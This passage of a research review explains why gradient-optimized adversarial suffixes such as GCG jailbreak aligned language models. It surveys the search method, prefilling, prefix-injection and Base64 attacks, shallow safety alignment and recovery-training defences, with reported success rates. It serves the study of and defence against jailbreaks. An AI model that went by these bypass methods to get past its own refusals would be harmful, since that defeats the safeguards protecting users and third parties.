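# Why Gradient-Optimized Adversarial Suffixes Work on Language Models: Forced Openings, Unfamiliar Text or Non-Robust Features

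## Adversarial examples, safety training and how a suffix is found

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, tuned by a computer search, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a language model comply. It usually looks like gibberish made of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of code, but it can get a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Its suffixes worked on the open models they were tuned against and on several commercial chatbots of the time.

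It is much clearer that adversarial suffixes work than why they work. The competing explanations draw on two older lines of research, one on image classifiers that fail on doctored pictures and one on how chatbots learn to refuse.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer stretch of $H$ tokens is the product of the single steps:

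$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each token of a reply therefore becomes part of the input for the next one, so how a reply begins makes some continuations likely and others very unlikely. Much of the argument about suffixes depends on this effect.

Developers first pretrain such a model to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and it picks up harmful knowledge in the process. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a pretrained model is poor at following instructions, probably because internet text contains few pairs of instruction and answer. Developers therefore fine-tune it on tasks phrased as instructions, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to push it toward outputs that human raters prefer.

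Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The training data pairs such requests with apologies, and the model generalizes from a limited number of examples to harmful requests it has never seen. In the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), one of GCG's inventors, stresses that this training only plasters over the harmful knowledge and leaves it in place. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

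A chatbot's user writes only part of the model's input. The application wraps the user's message in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that separate the message from the model's reply, and often puts the developer's instructions in front. The input ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, and the user can't change that marker. Carlini and colleagues emphasize this because it makes an attack harder than in some earlier work, where the attacker controlled the text right up to the start of the model's output. An adversarial suffix comes at the end of the user's message, so the marker sits between it and the reply.

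### Doctored images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by optimization so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. In the standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to find such pairs. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that made the network give $x + r$ that label. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, to label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

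Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left the classifier right about half the time. The optimized changes were about a sixteenth of that size, and the classifier was never right. So the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or had been trained on entirely separate data. Researchers call this transfer, meaning that an attack succeeds on a model it was not optimized for.

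Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" of the space of possible images, which random sampling almost never hits. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the cause is instead linear arithmetic in many dimensions. If a unit computes a weighted sum over $n$ pixels, and the average size of a weight is $m$, then raising every pixel with a positive weight by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

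That reasoning also yields a one-step attack. The gradient of the loss $J$ (a number that measures how wrong the model is) gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. The attacker keeps only the signs and takes a small step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\eta$ for the change to the image. On handwritten digits, this single step raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A stronger network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

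It's worth noticing that the recipe worked before anyone agreed on the reason. The same is true of suffixes.

### Why text was harder

Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because they describe the effect of very small changes. An attacker can make a pixel one percent brighter, but can only replace a token with a different token, such as "kettle" with "teapot". Replacing a word can also change what the text means. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, a sentiment classifier should change its answer, so the change doesn't reveal a flaw in the classifier.

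Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients anyway. A model can represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per character in the alphabet, all zeros except for a one at the character present. The rest of the model is differentiable, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry, including the zeros. The gradient for the "P" entry gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if "P" stood in that place, so one backward pass through the network scores every possible swap. In one example, changing a single letter in the word "mood" moved a news story from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Swapping whole words was much less effective. When the swaps had to preserve meaning, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

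Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, added tokens before or after the original text without changing the text itself. They searched for a single trigger that would work on every input in a dataset. Several triggers were just one word. One model was trained to classify whether a second sentence follows from a first, and adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made it label 99.43% of the valid inferences as contradictions. They traced this to a known bias in the training data, so the trigger exploited a pattern that helped the model on ordinary examples. Another trigger made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce racist text, though GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome.

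The next step toward GCG was *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which was meant to study what a model had learned in pretraining, not to attack it. The method searched for extra tokens that would draw out this knowledge. It used the gradient only to shortlist candidate swaps, then ran the model on each candidate to find the best one. On film reviews, a string of apparently random words got 91.4% accuracy from RoBERTa, against 85.2% for a prompt in plain English. Any account of jailbreak suffixes ought to allow for the fact that strings without apparent meaning can also steer a model toward correct answers.

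None of this carried over easily to chatbots. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model and fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. With the optimized tokens placed after the question, ARCA made Vicuna produce the target toxic words in 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%. On GPT-2 the figures were 84% and 16%.

The low scores on Vicuna could have meant that the model was robust or that the searches were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build puzzles on GPT-2 that they knew had solutions. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA failed on more than two thirds. This suggests the searches were weak, so their low scores on Vicuna were very little evidence that it was robust. Carlini and colleagues also found that, for chatbots that accept images,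 altered images could produce toxic text every time, and they conjectured that a better search would do the same with text alone. GCG appeared the following month.

### What GCG optimizes

GCG needs a number to push down. The obvious choice would be one tied to a complete harmful answer, but many different answers would count as compliance, and a target answer would tie the suffix to a single request. Zou and colleagues aimed at the affirmative opening instead: the first words of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. If $x^{\star}$ stands for the tokens of that opening and $x_{1:n}$ for everything the model reads before its reply, the loss is

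$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

This loss is zero when the opening is certain and grows as the opening gets less likely. The search can change only the suffix tokens, not the request or the chat template.

The restatement guards against suffixes that simply change the subject. A suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would make "Sure" very likely but would be useless to an attacker. The loss contains no term for harm, for refusal or for the rest of the reply. Zou and colleagues report that the rest tends to follow once the opening is in place, as if the model had switched into a different "mode". The search targets the opening, but that doesn't establish whether the opening breaks the refusal or whether the suffix affects the model in some other way that first shows up in the opening.

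### How the search runs

Testing every possible single-token swap in the suffix would take far too many runs of the model, because each position has tens of thousands of candidate tokens. GCG narrows the search with a method borrowed from HotFlip and AutoPrompt. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot entries at each position, then shortlists the tokens with the largest predicted drop in loss. It draws a random batch of swaps from these shortlists and runs the model on each to get the exact loss. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the process.

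The exact check is needed because the gradients are unreliable. As Kolter explains, they estimate the effect of adding a trace of a token, while the attack replaces one token completely. One smoother alternative is to optimize the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. This is easy, but the result would almost never correspond to any actual token, and a public chatbot accepts only text.

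A toy case shows one step. Suppose a model's vocabulary includes five nonsense tokens: *blip*, *dorn*, *fesk*, *mup* and *tilla*. The request is "Describe a teapot", the target opening consists of the tokens "Sure" and "teapots", and the suffix has two places and starts as *blip blip*. With that suffix the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.10, and gives "teapots" a probability of 0.50 once "Sure" is there. The target therefore has probability 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and the loss, in natural logarithms, is 3.00. Eight single swaps are possible. The gradient shortlists two for each place, and the model then runs on all four:

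| Suffix after the swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Actual probability of the target | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dorn blip* | 1.90 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| *mup blip* | 2.60 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| *blip fesk* | 2.20 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| *blip tilla* | 2.50 | 0.06 | 2.81 |

The swap with the best estimate, *dorn* in the first position, lowers the probability of the target. The best swap is *fesk* in the second position, which triples that probability. The suffix becomes *blip fesk*, and the next step computes new gradients from there. AutoPrompt differs from GCG only in choosing a single position before it looks at candidates. If it had chosen the first position, this step would have ended at *mup blip*, with a loss of 2.53. The search never used the meaning of *fesk*, which is why suffixes tend to come out as gibberish.

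To get a suffix that works on many requests, GCG adds up the losses for several requests and looks for token swaps that lower the total. The suffix's universality is how well it works on requests outside that set, on the same model.

### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested the method on two small open chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the harder test, the model had to output, word for word, a particular harmful string, and the optimized tokens made up the entire user message. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama-2. AutoPrompt, the best of the older methods, reached 25% and 3%.

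In the second test, the researchers optimized one suffix on a small set of harmful requests and attached it to 100 others. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers when attacked, and counted any reasonable attempt as an answer. The suffix succeeded on 98% of the new requests on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2. AutoPrompt also scored 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2, which suggests that Vicuna's refusals were easy to overcome and that the Llama-2 results are more informative.

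On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on only 56% of requests when it tuned a separate suffix for each, while one shared suffix succeeded on 84% of requests it had not been tuned on. Possibly, tuning one suffix on many requests pushes the search toward something general about refusal, while a search on one request can get stuck in its details. But AutoPrompt showed the opposite pattern, 45% with separate suffixes and 35% with a shared one, so any conclusion from the GCG result should be tentative.

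These results come from models that are now several generations old. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) re-tested the attack on newer open models and found that larger models resisted better than smaller ones. It also found that scoring replies by their opening words greatly overstated success compared with having GPT-4o judge them. A reply can evidently pass a check on its first words without being a harmful answer, so high success rates from older work that checked only the opening deserve some suspicion.

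### Two ways for safety training to fail

Shortly before GCG appeared, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two general reasons why jailbreaks work. Most later discussion of suffixes uses its terms.

The first is competing objectives. A chatbot is trained to predict text well, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set the first two objectives against the third. Wei and colleagues give the example of prefix injection, in which the user asks the model to start its reply with a phrase such as "Absolutely! Here's" and then makes a harmful request. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. A refusal after that opening would be very unlikely in pretraining text, so the model carries on. This worked on GPT-4 for only 22% of 32 harmful prompts. The figure fell to 6% when the injected phrase was "Hello!", close to the 3% for the prompts alone, so the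 wording of the opening mattered.

Their other failure mode is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can process some inputs that are out-of-distribution for safety training, meaning unlike the text used in that stage. One example is Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into an unreadable run of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned Base64 in pretraining. Given harmful requests in Base64, with an instruction to reply in the same code, it answered 34% of them. The attack requires a model that can read the code, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, answered 3%.

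Wei and colleagues say very little about optimized strings. They contrast jailbreaks with the older literature on adversarial examples, partly because jailbreaks "tend to be human-interpretable", and they leave attacks that use a model's internal parameters, as GCG does, to future research. Others have since extended the paper's two explanations to suffixes, but *Jailbroken* provides no evidence on whether they apply.

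Optimized suffixes fit awkwardly into the competing-objectives explanation. A GCG suffix aims at the same kind of opening as prefix injection, and the second half of the explanation, that the model continues as it began, still applies. The first half is harder to apply because prefix injection contains an instruction that a model trained to follow instructions will follow, while most optimized strings contain nothing a person would recognize as an instruction. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes them as "unintelligible and opaque" for this reason.

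Mismatched generalization has the reverse problem. The strings are unlike anything in a normal safety dataset. But unlike Base64, which hides the harmful request, a suffix leaves it in plain English at the front of the message, exactly the form that safety training covers. Strangeness is also not enough by itself, and something about the particular tokens has to matter. PEZ, another gradient-based search in the tests by Zou and colleagues, also picked tokens without requiring them to form sentences, but its shared suffix worked on 1% of new requests on Llama-2, compared with 84% for GCG's.

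### Three explanations of the suffix

The first explanation, which keeps the useful part of the competing-objectives account, is that the suffix forces the model to begin its reply affirmatively, and this opening then leads it to comply. An experimenter can check this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. If the explanation is right, prefilling an affirmative opening without the suffix should produce as much compliance as the suffix does.

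The second view, which comes from mismatched generalization, is that the suffix takes the whole input outside the text that safety training covered, so refusal fails to start. If so, stranger suffixes should work better. Researchers measure strangeness by perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. Its logarithm is the average negative log probability per token, the same measure that GCG uses as its loss. A suffix that reads like an ordinary sentence and has equally low perplexity should have little effect.

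The third explanation comes from research on images and holds that the gibberish is meaningful to the model. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps prediction on ordinary data but that a small deliberate change can reverse, and a suffix might pack many of these patterns into a short string. Models learn the patterns from their data, so a suffix tuned on one model should also work on others that learned from similar data, even when their architectures differ. Zou and colleagues mention non-robust features as a possible reason for this transfer. Kolter favors shared pretraining data as the cause and uses non-robust features to illustrate it, but calls all of this a hypothesis.

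## The view that the suffix forces an affirmative opening

The simplest explanation of adversarial suffixes is that a successful one only produces the affirmative opening that GCG's loss rewards. Zou and colleagues chose the loss on this intuition. On this view, the gibberish matters only for its effect on the first few words of the reply, and the model continues from them as language models generally do.

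### Why a reply goes on as it began

When people write "Sure, here is the recipe", the recipe nearly always follows. A model that predicts such text well must therefore give the recipe a high probability after that opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured this tendency in two pretrained models without safety training, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with one refusal and one harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each successive token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose steeply over the first few tokens and then levelled off at roughly 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next. So even without safety training, a model tends to continue a refusal or a harmful answer once it has begun.

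This tendency is the pretraining side of the conflict that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. They explain another jailbreak, refusal suppression, in the same way as prefix injection. The user forbids apologies and words such as "cannot" or "unfortunately", which rules out the usual first words of a refusal, and the model continues from whatever opening it writes instead. A suffix might have the same effect without giving any instruction, though the distinction is not always clear. One of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimized included a half-readable request to repeat the user's first sentence along with the word "Sure".

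### Where safety training acts

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly had not taught models to stop partway through a harmful answer. If it had, the tendency to continue from an affirmative opening would not be enough for the attack to work.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then put such words at the start of replies by the pretrained version, which has no safety training. It produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions without these openings, 16.4% with "I cannot", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

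To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they compared each chat model with its pretrained version, one token at a time. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer $y$ to each instruction $x$. Both models then read the answer up to position $k$ and predicted the next token. The gap between the two predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

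where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. For both Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later on. Deep inside a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted much the same words as the model without safety training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The measurement is limited because a divergence doesn't show whether a change makes the model safer, and chat training also alters tone and format. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work unrelated to safety had found the difference fading in the same way. Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers raised its rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 88.9%. They repeated the training with a penalty that strongly held the predictions for the first five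 tokens close to the original model's and only weakly constrained the later ones. The rate then reached only 4.6%, compared with 86.2% when the weak penalty applied at every position. Protecting the first five tokens therefore preserved nearly all of the model's refusals.

Qi and colleagues attribute the fact that training stops so early to the data. People who write example refusals don't start them with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores only replies that the model produces, and a model that always opens with an apology almost never reaches the middle of a harmful reply.

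Lyu and colleagues also argue, as *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) did before them, that the early tokens of a refusal get most of the training. Training raises the score of each token in the example refusal with a push proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the first word of a refusal starts at 0.01, the push is 0.99. If a later word already has a probability of 0.98, because it follows naturally from the words before it, the push is only 0.02. However, the theorem by Lyu and colleagues assumes that later tokens are almost certain. At the measured probability of about 0.5, the push on them would be weaker but far from negligible, so this effect may explain part of why training is shallow, but probably not all of it.

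### Prefilling

If safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply, writing those words for the model should remove most of the protection. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the first tokens of harmful answers, without using optimization or changing the request. The attack success rate rose from zero with no prefilled tokens to 42.1% with five and 57.0% with 40.

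Newer models have the same weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models that anyone can download and got harmful answers from all of them. Across six recent models, a generic opening such as "Sure, I can help you with that" succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, while one that named the requested task succeeded on 47.1%. More elaborate openings did better still. This fits Zou and colleagues' choice to make their target restate the request, and means agreement alone accounts for only part of the effect.

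Longer prefills can defeat models that resist short ones. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused only about 0–15% of requests when the prefilled harmful text was long, up to 2,500 tokens. Adding an extra assistant turn containing only the word "assistant" right after that text raised refusals to at least 90%. Similarly, when Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of models that write it out before answering, several models completed the harmful content there but then refused in the final answer. The tendency to continue harmful text seems to weaken when a new part of the output begins, perhaps because safety training has tied refusal to the markers that open a reply.

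### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness, and their attempt gives some evidence about suffixes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on safety examples, half of which were ordinary refusals. In the other half, the reply starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then breaks off into a refusal. They also included harmless requests to keep the model useful, then ran GCG from scratch against the fine-tuned model.

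| Attack | Success before recovery training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness, and a reply counted as a success only if it received the highest score. AdvBench is the set of requests that Zou and colleagues introduced with GCG.

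The training included no suffixes, yet it cut their success rate by at least half. This is the expected result if suffixes work by starting a reply that the model then continues. But the training may also have made the model more cautious in general. It cut the success rate of Code Attack, an unrelated jailbreak that Qi and colleagues class among those that exploit out-of-distribution inputs, from 82.5% to 53.5%. Co-author Prateek Mittal said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary for a robust defense but not sufficient.

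Recovery also doesn't extend far beyond the lengths used in training. When Qi and colleagues trained on harmful starts of at most five tokens, five-token prefills succeeded only 3.0% of the time, but 40-token prefills succeeded 41.8% of the time. Other methods affect later parts of the reply. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, and the models resisted prefilling better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request and commits to a decision before it replies. Training changed its predictions most around that decision, and overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. The reply still depended on an early commitment, but that commitment was no longer in the first words of a refusal.

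The start of a reply may not be the only place where inserted text can break a refusal. Lyu and colleagues let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B gave harmful replies more than 75% of the time. After recovery training in the style of Qi and colleagues, 25-token prefills succeeded against Llama-2 only 3.8% of the time, but insertions of the same length succeeded 18.4% of the time. When Lyu and colleagues trained on the insertions instead, the success rate for insertions fell to 2.7%, and GCG's success rate on 200 other requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%.

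That is a much larger drop for GCG than Qi and colleagues achieved, and it suggests that suffixes depend heavily on the tendency to continue. Lyu and colleagues compared GCG's success only on the original model and the insertion-trained one. The result would be more convincing if they had also tested a model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary refusals. Two attacks that use readable prompts also became less successful, so the training may again have had a broad effect.

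### The view as a formula

Let "opening" mean that the reply begins with the affirmative opening, and "comply" that the whole reply answers the harmful request. Then

$$P(\text{comply}) = P(\text{opening}) \, P(\text{comply} \mid \text{opening}) + P(\text{no opening}) \, P(\text{comply} \mid \text{no opening})$$

This is true of any model and any input. The forced-opening view adds the claim that a suffix changes only the probability of the opening and leaves both conditional probabilities unchanged.

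Suppose that without a suffix a model opens with agreement 2% of the time, and that it complies in 80% of the replies that open this way and in 1% of the others. Its overall compliance rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.6%. If a suffix raises the probability of the opening to 90% and changes nothing else, compliance rises to 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.01, or about 72%. Prefilling makes the opening certain, so compliance is 80%, slightly higher than with the suffix. The results of Qi and colleagues have the same pattern. Before recovery training, prefilling succeeded on 42–57% of the HEx-PHI instructions and GCG on 36.5%.

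The claim can be tested by prefilling the same opening twice, once with the suffix in the user's message and once without. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $o$ the exact words of the opening, the view predicts

$$P(\text{comply} \mid x, s, o) = P(\text{comply} \mid x, o)$$

If this view is right, the suffix should have no further effect on compliance once the opening is fixed. In the invented example, compliance should be 80% with or without the suffix. Prefilling is a fair way to fix the opening because the model's next-token probabilities are the same whether the model or an experimenter wrote the words. But the openings have to match word for word. Otherwise the suffix could appear to have a further effect only because it led the model to an opening that produces compliance more often.

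If compliance were 95% with the suffix and 80% without, the strict version of the view would be false. The opening would still account for most of the suffix's effect, because raising its probability from 2% to 90% would by itself raise compliance from under 3% to 72%. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports results of this kind, with many suffixes raising success even on replies already prefilled with agreement.

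The recovery experiment gives a rougher test of the same claim. If a suffix can change only the probability of the opening, its success rate can't exceed the higher of the model's compliance rates with and without that opening. After recovery training, the model complied at most 4.5% of the time on HEx-PHI when up to 40 tokens of its reply were prefilled, and almost never without a prefilled opening. A suffix that only supplied the opening should therefore have succeeded on no more than about 5% of the instructions, but GCG succeeded on 18.4%. The comparison is weakened because the prefilled words came from GPT-3.5's answers rather than GCG's target, and the GCG figure is the average of the three best runs out of ten. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that suffixes do more than supply the opening.

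### Asking for the opening

A comparison by Zou and colleagues seems to count strongly against the view. If the opening is what matters, asking for it ought to work better than it did in their tests. When they added an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" to 388 harmful requests, GPT-3.5 complied with 5.7% of them, against 1.8% for the requests alone, and GPT-4 with 13.1%, against 8.0%. The best single suffixes, tuned on other models, reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. On Google's PaLM-2, the instruction never worked, while a suffix succeeded on 36.1% of requests.

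But asking for an opening is much weaker than forcing one, because the model can decline the instruction along with the request. In terms of the formula, asking may barely raise the probability of the opening. With the invented values above, a success rate of 5.7% would mean that the model opened with agreement only about 6% of the time. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the model seldom gives the opening or gives it and then refuses. Zou and colleagues describe the manual approach as only marginally successful and say that slightly better safety training could easily block it.

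The requested words were also a poor test of the view. Unlike GCG's target, "Sure, here's" doesn't name the task, and the prefilling results of Struppek and colleagues show that naming it matters a lot. On Pythia-12B, an open model, asking worked about as well as the suffixes, with nearly 100% success for both. Asking scored low on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which shows that a suffix does more than request "Sure", but not whether it does more than prefilling would.

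### Replies that agree and then fail to deliver

Some suffixes fail even though their loss is low. For one request on Llama-2-7B-Chat, *AmpleGCG* (2024) traces such failures to the first token. A suffix can make nearly every word of the target likely, given the words before it, while "Sure" remains unlikely. The average loss over the target is then low, but the model starts with "Sorry" and never produces the rest of the target. *Don't Say No* (2024) found that the suffixes with the lowest loss weren't the most successful, and attributes this to the same problem. These failures are consistent with the forced-opening view, because the suffix never forced the opening.

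Some replies open as intended and still turn out harmless, which is a bigger problem for this view. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 begin with the target words more than 60% of the time. This was close to ideal by GCG's measure, yet the model finished the reply harmlessly.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, found that this was common. They ran GCG on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled 800 replies by hand, counting a success only if the answer was complete, on topic and realistic. On each model, about 90% of the attacks failed, but the failures differed. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but began with the target words and then stopped short or went off topic. In one example, the reply to a request about planting a bomb on a plane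 opened with "Sure" and then gave gardening advice. As GCG's loss fell, outright refusals became rarer and these empty answers more frequent, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Prefilling the exact target, which brings the loss to zero, eliminated outright refusals but hardly raised the success rate.

So the probability of compliance after the standard opening can be low, and it varies from model to model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models to correct themselves after this phrase. If so, the opening could still be what matters, but GCG was optimizing for the wrong one. On Llama-3, GCG's success rate rose from 16% to 70% when they replaced the target with openings after which the model did go on to answer. This gives some support to a weaker form of the forced-opening view, in which the exact opening matters and agreement by itself isn't enough.

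Geisler and colleagues went further and replaced the fixed opening with a score for the harmfulness of whole replies. GCG's success roughly doubled on Llama-2 and Llama-3, so searching for suffixes that produce "Sure, here is" tends to miss some effective ones. Geisler and colleagues call the standard objective "inconsistent" because a lower loss doesn't reliably mean a more effective attack. The loss is therefore a poor guide to what GCG's successful suffixes do.

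## The view that the suffix takes the model outside its safety training

The forced-opening view doesn't explain why a string of gibberish makes an affirmative opening likely. One possibility is that a request with the string attached doesn't trigger refusal. People write readable requests for safety training, and few if any of them end in a run of word fragments and stray brackets. A model that learned to refuse from these examples may have learned nothing about how to respond when the string is present, and so may try to be helpful, as the rest of its training taught it to.

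This is mismatched generalization applied to suffixes. One of its two conditions, that the model must still be able to process the input, is easy to forget. A model that can't will produce confused output, which is no use to an attacker.

### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

A suffix could be out of distribution for safety training because its tokens are rare, because they are common but rarely occur together, or because safety training never included such a string after a harmful request. The evidence differs for each of these explanations.

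Some tokens are rare in a model's training data because developers sometimes build the vocabulary from a different sample of text. These "glitch tokens" can make models behave bizarrely. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), which optimized strings for many purposes besides jailbreaks, found several glitch tokens recurring in its attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But ordinary brackets and punctuation also recurred, as did part of the marker that Llama-2's chat template puts around the user's message. Restricting the search to non-alphabetic tokens produced one string that made the model reveal its hidden instructions 80% of the time, against 69% and 73% for two strings from the standard set. But when the task was to make a customer-service bot promise a refund, a non-alphabetic string worked only about 10% of the time, while most of the others worked every time.

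So glitch tokens may help, but the attacks don't depend on them. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which adding a single space, one of the most common tokens, after the chat template led open models to answer harmful requests. The paper attributes the effect to the contexts in which single tokens appear in pretraining text. Rare tokens are also a poor fit for mismatched generalization, because the model never learned to handle tokens that are rare in pretraining.

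Rare combinations fit this view much better, and *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) gives a clear example. The software that splits text into tokens normally splits a given text in one fixed way, but other splits are possible. If "teapot" is normally split into "tea" and "pot", it could also be split into "te", "ap" and "ot". Models still understand text split in these unusual ways, but under some of these splits they answered harmful requests that they refused under the normal one. In those cases, their ability to understand text carried over to the unusual input, but their refusal training did not. A GCG suffix is also a rare combination, but the parallel is loose because the unusual splits change the tokens of the request itself, while the suffix leaves the request unchanged.

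The remaining possibility is that safety training did not cover the combination of request and suffix. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) compared harmful inputs that had the same meaning but different forms, such as a request spread over several turns, put into an image or translated, and found that the form affected whether the model behaved safely. On this reading, adding a suffix turns a request the model can handle into a new kind of input, which meets both conditions of mismatched generalization. But the conditions are then too easy to meet. Safety training has presumably never included a request for bomb instructions followed by a fact about Viking ships, and if that kind of novelty were enough, any added sentence would work as a jailbreak.

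This vagueness may be why researchers disagree about how to classify suffixes. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) classifies prompts found by search as cases of competing objectives. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) put GCG in a separate category, lack of robustness, which they define as regions of harmful input with too few training examples. That is hard to distinguish from mismatched generalization. They also treat prefilling as mismatched generalization, but in the reply rather than the prompt. This seems right, and it means the forced-opening view and this one can both be true. Example refusals rarely start with agreement, as Qi and colleagues noted, so a forced opening also takes the model outside the text that safety training covered.

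### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

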